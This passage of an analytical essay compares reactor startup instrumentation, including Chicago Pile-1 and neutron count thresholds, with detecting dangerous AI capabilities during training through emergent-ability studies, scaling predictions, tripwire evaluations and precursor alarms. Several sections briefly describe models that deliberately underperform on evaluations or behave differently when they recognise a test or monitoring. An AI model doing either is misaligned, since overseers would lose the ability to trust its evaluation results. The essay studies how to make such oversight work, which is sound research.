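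The filling stage was harder still, because an empty core has no fuel to multiply the source's neutrons. The standard detectors would have needed a source of 40 million neutrons per second to reach 2 counts. Engel and colleagues proposed adding much more sensitive detectors in the instrument shaft, which would reach the same count with a source of only 200,000 neutrons per second. The final withdrawal would then need the strongest source, at 7 million neutrons per second. An antimony-beryllium source would have to start at about 400 million to still emit 7 million after a year.

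The reactor's first loading required a separate neutron source. Before staff added the enriched uranium, the salt would contain only about half a percent of the uranium-234 that supplied most of the fuel's neutrons, too little to give a reference count even on the sensitive detectors. Engel and colleagues also wanted a source that staff could remove, to compare the count with and without it.

All these figures came from a simplified model, and Engel and colleagues warned that they could be wrong by a factor of ten. They therefore advised staff to put a source into the empty reactor and measure the count before choosing a permanent source.

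### Permission to start below the minimum

Because limiting an accident and monitoring the core are separate needs, a regulator can relax the minimum count rate if a plant shows that it meets both in some other way. By 1975, long delays had kept Unit 2 of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina from running at power, and its startup sources had decayed so much that the plant could no longer be sure of reaching 3 counts per second. Its operator asked to start at 0.3 instead of replacing the sources, which would regain their strength once the reactor ran. The NRC agreed, for the first core load only, and had earlier allowed the same at the Cooper plant.

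The operator had reanalyzed an accident in which a control rod drops out of the core, assuming that spontaneous fission was the only neutron source. The calculated fuel temperature was slightly higher than in the earlier analysis but stayed within the design limit. An uncontrolled rod withdrawal would be less severe than the case the NRC had already accepted.

The NRC noted that the detectors could read down to 0.1 counts per second and that the noise was below that, so a count of 0.3 would be at least three times the noise. The operators knew this core well, having brought it critical more than 20 times in recent tests by withdrawing about 69 control rods each time. Starting from 0.3, the count should pass the usual minimum of 3 before they had withdrawn 53 rods, so the signal would be poor at first but good for the last part of the approach.

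The plant kept its interlocks and changed only the minimum count. The interlocks blocked rod withdrawal if a detector read too low, read too high, was out of order or was not in its startup position. These checks cover more failures than a minimum count alone, including the kind of saturation that misled the experimenters at Vinča. None of them directly tests whether the reading changes when the core does. Operators test that by moving the rods a little and watching the count.

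## The argument for applying the practice to AI

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his team brought the first artificial reactor, Chicago Pile-1, to criticality in the same way, by moving a rod a little and watching the count. The reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Two writers on AI have since cited this startup in arguing about what keeps a dangerous experiment safe.

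### Chicago Pile-1

The team began counting neutrons while they were still building the pile. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report released ten years later, describes the method. Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that activity. This ratio fell as the pile grew and, like the inverse count rate, would reach zero at criticality. It would have stayed constant if the uranium and graphite could only just have sustained a chain reaction in a pile of infinite size.

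| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The last column adds the prediction from a straight line through each reading and the one above it. Fermi estimated the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. The early predictions are too low, which is the safer error because anyone relying on them would have become cautious too soon.

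Accounts differ on whether the first neutrons came from a separate source. Fermi reported that the uranium's own neutrons were "a perfectly adequate source" for these measurements and that the team added no other. His description of the startup does not mention a separate source either. The team did use radium-beryllium sources in smaller test piles, which may explain the disagreement. Chicago Pile-1 had a readable count without a startup neutron source because it held tens of tonnes of uranium and the team could measure at its centre.

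The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the people present, describes how George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps on the day. After an early step, Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the trace would level off, and it did. At 3:25 in the afternoon he asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did.

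Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when the level had risen about 16,000-fold and the pile was producing roughly half a watt.

Other records disagree on some of this. Fermi gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium removed. He writes that an automatic safety device ended the run, but in *The First Reactor* he gives the order to end it himself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) puts the run at less than five minutes.

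### Understanding or safety measures

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They also tell the story of the pile, which had no containment building, stood in the middle of a city, and was made of bricks stacked by high-school dropouts waiting for their draft notices. They argue that the pile did not end in disaster because Fermi understood the chain reaction, and that visible safety measures had little to do with it.

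Fermi knew, for example, how narrow his margin was. When k is only just above 1, the reaction cannot grow without the few neutrons that arrive late, so it grows slowly. Above about 1.0065, it no longer depends on them, and the power rises faster than anyone can respond. Fermi stopped at 1.0006, which used about a tenth of that margin. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can model AI anywhere near as well, and that inspectors and rulebooks cannot make up for that.

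The pile had more safeguards than this version suggests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes an automatic control rod, a physicist with an axe ready to cut the rope that held an emergency rod, and a squad waiting to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Fermi's report adds three separate detector circuits, any one of which could send in all the rods, and an interlock that kept one safety rod in the pile unless the neutron level was low. In that report, the group that built the controls says it made them elaborate because it did not know how the first pile would behave.

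The recollection of Norman Hilberry, the man with the axe, supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view. He recalled in Argonne National Laboratory's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field* that he "felt silly as hell" because everyone knew the scientific work would be all right.

But theory alone had given the wrong size. The design called for about 75 layers, and the pile became critical at about 56. Fermi writes that the team took measurements partly to avoid reaching the critical size by accident. He needed the theory to know what to plot and the neutron counts to find the layer at which the pile would become critical. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that he could have been wrong if some unforeseen effect had raised k as the neutron level grew.

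I would keep a weaker version of the lesson. The neutron counts and automatic rods were useful because people who understood the reaction had chosen what to measure and when to stop. An AI developer could copy the counting and the stopping without a comparable understanding of training.

### What would correspond to what

Writers on AI often draw nuclear comparisons, but usually not to reactor startup. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that authors use the analogy for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being similar. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training to uranium enrichment because both are long, expensive processes that outsiders might monitor and that rely on an input few can produce. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) comes closer to reactor safety,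 citing nuclear disasters as evidence that an external safety device cannot make up for an unsafe design. It proposes teaching a model values from the start of pretraining.

None of these works compares reactor startup with dangerous-capability evaluations. The table below extends the earlier pairings of detectors, control rods and criticality, and neither the table nor those pairings come from a source.

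| Reactor | AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor (k) | How much of a dangerous capability the model has | k is one number with a physical definition. A capability is a mixture of skills with no agreed unit. |
| Criticality (k = 1) | Capability threshold | Physics fixes criticality. People choose the threshold. |
| Startup neutron source | Tasks easy enough for a model below the threshold to score on | The core multiplies the source's neutrons, so the count depends on k. Easy tasks may depend on some other skill. |
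| Detector | Dangerous-capability evaluation | A core cannot recognise a detector. A model may recognise a test and behave differently. |
| Withdrawing control rods | Further training | Pushing a rod back in lowers k. Halting training leaves the capability where it is. |
| Power | Harm done with the capability | Power climbs continuously from almost nothing. A single use of a model could do severe harm. |

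The neutron source is the hardest part of reactor startup to match with an AI equivalent. Easier tasks fit better than elicitation, because they do the source's main job of giving a reading while the system is still far from the threshold. Elicitation resembles a source in that better prompting can raise a score without changing the model, much as a stronger source raises the neutron count without changing the multiplication factor k. But elicitation can also include further training, which does change the model. Operators need a reading but not always an added source, and Chicago Pile-1 started up without one. Some AI capabilities might likewise show up in ordinary tests.

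Inserting control rods shuts down a reactor, but returning to an earlier checkpoint does nothing about copies of the later one that somebody has stolen or released. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights.

### Four premises

The argument for carrying the practice over to AI can be put as four premises:

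1. As a model approaches a dangerous capability, something measurable grows beforehand.
2. Developers can trust the measurement.
3. They can convert it into a distance from a known threshold.
4. They have room to stop once that distance is short.

If all four hold, a developer could follow a model's approach to a threshold much as an operator follows a core's approach to criticality. Each can fail separately, with different results.

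In a reactor, subcritical multiplication guarantees that the signal grows before the reactor reaches criticality. The physicist Samuel Allison recalled, in an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that an assembly built in May 1942 was too small to sustain a chain reaction but multiplied neutrons enough to convince the team that a larger one would work. If an AI capability appeared without a precursor, every test for it would read zero until the threshold. A rule requiring an earlier signal would then either stop all training or lead developers to measure something irrelevant.

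An unreliable measurement is arguably worse than none, because people act on it. The experimenters at Vinča kept going because two saturated detectors showed the pattern they expected. An evaluation score might likewise stay flat because the model deliberately underperformed, or rise only because the model got better at following instructions.

Suppose a trustworthy score on a set of cyberattack tasks rises from 20 to 40 percent. The developer knows that the model has improved, but not whether it is halfway to the threshold or nearly there. Fermi could predict the layer at which his pile would go critical because he knew that the ratio he was tracking would reach zero at that point. To make a similar prediction, the developer would need to know which test score corresponds to the threshold.

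A cautious developer could do without that knowledge by stopping at the first clear rise, but this would lead to false alarms. Late in the morning of 2 December, the automatic rod slammed into the pile because somebody had set its trip level too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. Mistakenly halting a training run that takes months would be much more expensive.

Even an accurate warning is useful only if there is room to stop. This need is easy to overlook because a reactor at startup has so much room. At Chicago the neutron level took a minute or two to double, and any one of the cadmium strips was enough to make the pile subcritical. The supplement makes a related point in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, with the example of OceanGate, a company that took customers down to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its submersible with acoustic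 sensors and strain gauges to monitor the hull, but the vessel imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard. Warning signs are little use to people who do not know how to respond, and a company that does know may still decide not to act.

### Three conclusions

The premises can support requirements of different strength. The weakest is that developers should test for dangerous capabilities during training as well as at the end. This requirement hardly needs the reactor comparison, because it is justified if a capability can appear partway through a run and matter before release. Even someone who expects capabilities to arrive without warning could accept it, since frequent tests would find them sooner.

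A stronger requirement is that developers show beforehand that their tests would detect the capability while the model is still below the threshold. This requires a signal that grows early and that developers can trust. The closest reactor practice is the minimum count rate, backed by a small rod movement to check that the count responds. Operators can't determine from either check how far the core is from criticality, and developers who met this requirement might still not know how far the model is from the threshold.

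The strongest requirement is that developers show the warning would come in time, and justifying it takes all four premises. A developer would have to compare the lead time, which is the interval between the warning and the event, with the time needed to respond. Suppose a company tests its model every four weeks and takes eight weeks to put new safeguards in place. A signal that appears just after one test goes unseen until the next, so it must appear at least twelve weeks before the model reaches the threshold, even if the test gives its result at once. Evidence that scores rise gradually during training would support the requirement to register the capability, but it would not show that the signal appears twelve weeks ahead.

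A developer who cannot show that a warning would come in time can instead put the safeguards in place before training begins. The accident analysis for the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment likewise did not rely on operators seeing a warning on their instruments.

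## Whether tests can register a capability before it is dangerous

A test that counts only complete successes on a long task may give no warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. The score can stay at zero for most of the model's improvement and then rise quickly.

### How a score stays at zero

If a practice cyberattack has ten independent steps, the model is equally reliable at each, and a single failure ruins the attempt, then the chance of completing the task is the per-step reliability raised to the tenth power. The second column below assumes that an evaluator marks each step separately.

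| Reliability per step | Steps right, on average | Chance of completing the task | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | close to 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | close to 0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | close to 0 |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, it will probably fail all of its 100 attempts and score the same as a model that can do nothing. The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one success. Raising the success rate per step from 50 to 70 percent adds less than 3 percentage points to the completion rate, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent adds nearly 50.

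A reactor's neutron count follows a similar curve, but the source keeps the gentle early part readable. An all-or-nothing test has nothing equivalent. (This parallel is an analytical device, not a published finding.)

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

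Versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction. The 13-billion version did better, but only the 175-billion version managed four- and five-digit sums. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

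A vocabulary test called Word in Context shows how a flat score can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which had much the same design as GPT-3 but 540 billion weights, and it scored above chance. More scale was enough, but nobody could have predicted that from GPT-3's flat score.

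Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring was part of the reason. For six tasks they also measured the cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss improved with size among the small models, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they called the scoring rule "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred in tasks where the model only had to choose between options. They also could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise.

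A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the researchers' choice of score. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about p^L, as in the ten-step example. This is only approximate because, as they concede, real tokens are not independent. The formula also fits the order in which GPT-3 learned its sums, with the longer ones last.

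"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 and related models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the paper scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved steadily with model size. It then returned to the all-or-nothing score with many more questions, and even the smallest models scored above chance. They had scored zero earlier because the tests had too few questions to detect a low success rate.

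Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit, one for choosing the right option and one for matching the right answer exactly. For LaMDA, a Google model, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The team also created a jump in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

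Sudden improvement on exam questions has been harder to explain by the choice of measure than sudden improvement on arithmetic. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applied two gradual measures, including the Brier score, to two exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Scores on both measures still improved markedly once the model's average prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level.

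Schaeffer and other co-authors later identified another difficulty with multiple-choice tests, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option 30 percent scores a point if the other three have 25, 25 and 20 percent, but not if they have 40, 20 and 10. To predict the score, a researcher must also predict how probability will move among the wrong options.

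Researchers still disagree about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes sudden abilities as among the most interesting effects of scale, then gives the objection that they may result from how the tests are scored.

The two sides disagree less about whether a warning is possible than they seem to, because both found a measure that improves before the all-or-nothing score does, at least on some tasks. Such a measure helps evaluators, but an attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may achieve nothing. The harm a model can do may therefore rise as steeply as the all-or-nothing score, even if its underlying skill improves smoothly.

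### Getting a reading earlier

Partial credit is the simplest remedy. An evaluator who counts completed steps can tell a model that is 50 percent reliable at each step from one that is 70 percent reliable. But real steps differ in difficulty, so the average number completed can stay high and barely change while the completion rate for the whole task rises sharply. Suppose a model is 99 percent reliable at nine steps and 1 percent reliable at the tenth. It gets 8.9 steps right on average but completes the task less than 1 percent of the time. If its reliability at the hard step rises to 80 percent, the average rises only to 9.7, while the completion rate rises to 73 percent.

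Evaluators can also set easier tasks that use the same skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, covers research that uses such tasks to predict later abilities. These tasks are comparable to a startup neutron source only if their scores depend on that skill.

A third approach is to keep the original task and have the model attempt it many more times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object to changing the score, because a smoother measure does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice. The score is successes divided by attempts. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question, so they could detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

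They used these very low scores to look for a pattern across models of different sizes. It was already known that the average prediction error falls in a regular way as models grow. If the error on each token of the correct answer does the same, the success rate for a model with N weights should be roughly

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

where c and α are constants that depend on the task. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

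log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α log N

The second equation turns a curve that rises late with model size into a line that a researcher can extend, as the inverse count rate plot does for rod position. Hu and colleagues do not make this comparison. Unlike the reactor line, this line has no known point that marks the threshold.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, from 30 million to 2.4 billion weights, and used the smaller ones to predict how the largest would score. The table gives the results of their more detailed method, which fits a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never got right, the method also uses those models' prediction error on the correct answer.

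| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Programming problems, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first row contains the paper's best-known result, a prediction within 0.05 percent of the true value. The last prediction is about 19 percent too high. Even that accuracy is impressive, because the small models would have scored at or near zero on an ordinary test of the ability.

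The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time and hides any small improvement. It also needs a quick way to mark answers. If each attempt took an hour, 100,000 attempts would take more than 11 years of running time, although many could run at once. Hu and colleagues had not tried the method on models with 10 billion weights or more.

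Some tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight that required picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows, so extending the line from small models would have underestimated the large ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 attempts.

They suggest that the acceleration may happen because a model contains more than one internal mechanism for a task, and a better one takes over as the model grows. They admit that they tested this only loosely. If it is right, researchers could fit a curve perfectly to the early scores and still fail to predict the later ones, because the early scores would reflect the weaker mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the need for understanding applies here.

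### How well predictions from smaller models hold up

OpenAI tried this kind of prediction on a much larger model. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff recorded predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training finished. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report describes the prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate, and attributes this to several smaller models having solved those problems often enough for staff to estimate their success rates.

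That condition matters for safety because the problems no small model can solve are the ones most like a dangerous capability that has not yet appeared. The same report describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did better.

Later work suggests that smooth trends are less common than the early successes implied. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped. Only a jump matches a test score that stays at zero until late, but any of these patterns would spoil a prediction.

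The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and his co-authors compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three showed different patterns between the groups. On a common-sense test, scores rose steadily in one group's models but went up and down in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer options. Lourie and his co-authors caution that these are problems with current practice, which better techniques might overcome.

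A more recent study, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), is partly encouraging. Very small models often seem to show no regular relationship between size and prediction error, and the study found that this was usually because researchers had not adjusted the training settings carefully enough. No pattern appeared with 4 combinations of settings at each size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256, even though some of the models had only 4 million weights.

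This result concerns prediction error. The 2026 study links it to abilities through earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their prediction error is the same. But developers often change the data between one model and the next, and training after pretraining also adds abilities. The study also warns that small errors grow when researchers extend a trend to much larger models, and that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity in test results.

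Forecasters outside the companies have done worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until around 2030. Most of the panel had been less optimistic about AI progress than Todd.

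Todd gives two reasons for the error. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

These forecasts were judgements about a whole industry, so they are weak evidence of how well a developer can predict its own next model from smaller versions. FrontierMath did register the ability, with a clearly measurable score of 40 percent. The forecasters misjudged how fast scores would rise, and nine months after that result the test had little room left for higher ones.

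### Tests that every model passes

A test that is too easy has the opposite fault. Once every new model passes it, the score can no longer show which is more capable, a problem it shares with the saturated detectors at Vinča.

The ten-step task illustrates how narrow a test's useful range can be. Its completion rate is between 5 and 95 percent only when per-step reliability is between about 74 and 99.5 percent. A single-step test covers reliabilities from 5 to 95 percent, but it nears its upper limit while the ten-step task can still measure improvement. A developer who wants to track reliability throughout training needs tests of several difficulties, each of which starts to register improvement before the easier one reaches its limit.

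In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) proposes pairing cheap tests with very demanding ones. A tripwire capability is an ability that should trigger stronger safeguards, much like a capability threshold. Karnofsky observes that most tests at the time were far easier than causing a catastrophe. Easy tests were enough while models did badly on them, because a model that failed was clearly far from the tripwire, but a model that passes one could be harmless or dangerous.

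Karnofsky therefore suggests defining a "limit eval" for each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run within about a year. For cyberattacks, people as skilled as the staff of a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. A model that did well might still lack the full capability in the outside world, but no practical test could then show this. He thinks the developer should therefore assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

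Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would use cheaper tests most of the time. A cheaper test must cover something that a model needs in order to pass the limit eval. Failing the cheaper test is then evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval, while passing it shows only that the cheaper test can no longer rule out the danger.

Using an easy test to check for a prerequisite of a hard task is useful, but it depends on an argument that the hard task requires that prerequisite. A model might be able to do the hard task without the supposed prerequisite, or it might fail the easy test because of poor elicitation. Karnofsky acknowledges the second problem when he writes that an evaluation has to approximate the best result someone could get by using the model effectively.

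### Checking the test and the model's behaviour

A low score is more convincing if the evaluator knows that the test can produce a high one. The evaluator can check this by running the test on a model already known to have the capability. If that model also scores badly, the fault lies in the tasks, the marking or the elicitation, and low scores from other models mean little.

This check shows only that the test registers the capability in a model that already has it. To give a warning, the score must also start rising earlier, and evaluators can look for that in smaller or earlier models from the same family. Schaeffer and colleagues did something similar for arithmetic. The largest GPT-3 model could do the sums, and by adding questions they found that accuracy also rose with size among the smaller ones. They wanted to explain the jump, but their experiment also showed which version of the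 test would have given a warning. However, it compared finished models of different sizes, not successive stages of one training run.

Evaluators need a substitute to try out a test for a capability that no model yet has. Karnofsky describes experiments in which human experts stand in for the AI and advise novices through a channel such as instant messaging. If the novices still fail, the test may be too hard for any adviser to make a difference, or remote advice may be less dangerous than people fear. If they succeed, the test can detect expert help, but this would not show whether it can detect a model with only part of an expert's ability, because a model's strengths and weaknesses may be quite unlike those of a half-trained human.

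Even a test that passes these checks can give a false reading, because models may recognise the test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' behaviour sometimes depends on whether anyone is monitoring them. Reactor staff can check a doubtful reading with a second detector or a longer count, because neutrons cannot respond to being counted, but repeating a test would not correct the score of a model that held back on every attempt.

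## Precursors within a training run

The predictions described so far came mostly from comparing finished models of different sizes. A developer training a model larger than any before it also needs warnings from the run itself. This requires a precursor, something measurable that appears in a model before the capability it helps to produce. Howe (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026) tested whether a precursor can predict when a small language model will gain a particular ability.

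### What an alarm has to get right

A developer can set an alarm to go off when a precursor reaches a certain level. The lead time is the time between the alarm and the capability's appearance, and an alarm is false if the capability never appears in that run.

An alarm should be judged on lead time, misses and false alarms together, because a useless alarm can do very well on one of them. An alarm that goes off on the first day of every training run has the longest possible lead time and never misses a new capability, but it also goes off when none is coming. An alarm that waits until the model has the capability gives no false alarms, but it leaves no time to act. Many quantities also rise before a capability arrives without being precursors of it, such as the amount of text the model has processed.

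False alarms are the hardest to measure, because measuring them requires runs in which the capability never appears. Howe produced some of these runs by training models that could not gain the capability no matter how long they trained. Howe argues that earlier researchers had proposed many warning signals without scoring them as forecasts, with a measured lead time and a controlled false-alarm rate.

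### Induction heads and hidden progress

Howe studied the ability to continue repeated text. If a document mentions Aldous Pemberton and "Aldous" appears again later, "Pemberton" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never appeared in the training data. Language models make such guesses with an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

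This circuit depends on another one, the previous-token head, in an earlier layer. The previous-token head adds to each token information about the token before it, so "Pemberton" carries a record that it followed "Aldous". When "Aldous" appears again, the induction head finds the token with the matching record and raises the probability that "Pemberton" comes next. Without those records the induction head has nothing to match, so the previous-token head has to form first. A one-layer network cannot combine the two heads this way.

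Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described this sequence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and found that the ability arrives abruptly. In the same year, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed that a network can appear to learn nothing for a long time while its weights move steadily towards a solution. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network that had learned clock arithmetic. It memorised its training examples early and only much later, quite suddenly, began to solve new ones, a pattern called grokking. The mechanism that produced the correct answers had been developing well before the network's scores on new examples rose.

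These studies showed that a model's behaviour can change suddenly after gradual internal changes. They did not determine how much warning someone monitoring those internal changes would get.

### Forecasts for 30 small models

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with frequent repetition. Their settings were identical except for the random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the starting weights. A model counted as having the ability once it gave the right token at least about seven times as much probability in repeated text as in fresh text, on two checks in a row. The models reached this threshold after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

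The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. In all 30 models, this happened before the ability appeared, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. The models also gained the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (where 1 is a perfect match).

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, the model's average prediction error, and used hindsight to choose its most favorable threshold. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, also at 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it went off 25 steps late. The loss was dropping because the models were already gaining the ability. Howe had planned to judge the two alarms by their rankings alone and reports that this plan was a mistake because it would have hidden a twentyfold difference in warning time.

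The models got slightly better at repeated text before the sudden improvement, but this early progress was almost unrelated to when the improvement came (the correlation was −0.03). Dangerous-capability evaluations also measure behaviour, so an evaluator giving partial credit might have seen progress in these models without learning which would gain the ability first.

Another 15 models could never gain the ability, because ten were trained on the same language without any repetition and five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

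Howe used half of the 30 successful runs to turn the alarm into a forecast that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right for all 15 remaining runs. Howe then published the rule and tested it on models trained afterwards. It was right for all ten wider models trained on a language with less repetition. It was right for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language, matching the 90 percent success rate it was designed for. Each test included three blocked models, and none set off the alarm.

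Public checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events. Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from three model families, with up to about a billion weights, and the previous-token head formed first in every family. An OLMo-2 model had the previous-token head but no sign of the ability after a billion tokens of training. The checkpoints are too far apart for precise timing, though, and the five Pythia models all gained the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't be used to test whether a precursor predicts differences in timing.

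### A language built to defeat the alarm

The first two languages were an easy test for the simple alarm. Apart from repetition, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only for induction. Models trained without repetition never formed such a head.

Howe therefore built a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. A previous-token head now improved ordinary predictions, and every model formed one, including ten that Howe had blocked from gaining the ability. The simple alarm gave a false warning in all ten, as Howe had predicted before running the experiment.

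Requiring two signals at the same check, the previous-token head and some early improvement on repeated text, fixed the problem. Neither was reliable alone, since the improvement signal also gave a brief false alarm in two of the ten models that later gained the ability. The combined alarm never went off in the blocked models. In the ten successful models, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared, and the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the models gained the ability.

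The precursor was necessary for the ability in both kinds of language, but only in the simpler kind was it evidence that the ability was coming. Many plausible precursors of dangerous capabilities look more like the second case. Skill at programming presumably comes before skill at breaking into computers, but developers want all their models to program well, so an alarm based on it would go off in every run. The worst-placed detector at the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment had a similar fault, because most of the neutrons it counted had never entered the core. (Howe draws neither parallel.)

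Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked models when the alarm suits the language. That result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 9 percent. The larger uncertainty is whether the blocked models resemble the cases that would cause false alarms in practice. Changing the language raised the simple alarm's false-alarm rate from zero to 100 percent.

### How far ahead the warning comes

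The forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps depended on the pace of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, the gap between the alarm and the ability appearing grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the amount of text per step increased the gap by a factor of 2.35. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened to leave the pace about the same.

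A proportional rule held up better. Across 80 runs, some of which took three times as long as others, the alarm typically came about 84 percent of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. Under Howe's revised rule, the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. The rule was right for all five successful runs in a third blind test, which used a learning rate Howe had not tried before. But after an alarm at step 5,300, it gives a range of about 5,900 to 7,200, more than four times as wide as the original rule's.

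Nobody has shown that the same proportion would apply to a large model. If it did, then even with continuous monitoring, a developer who needed eight weeks to put safeguards in place would have enough time only if the capability took about a year of training to emerge. Pretraining usually takes weeks or months.

### What remains unproven for frontier models

Howe studied one ability in small models, using a single graphics card, and does not claim that the method works on frontier models. The most basic obstacle to using it there is that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Researchers understood the induction head circuit before Howe began, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes able to plan a cyberattack. Interpretability research, which studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, would have to produce one.

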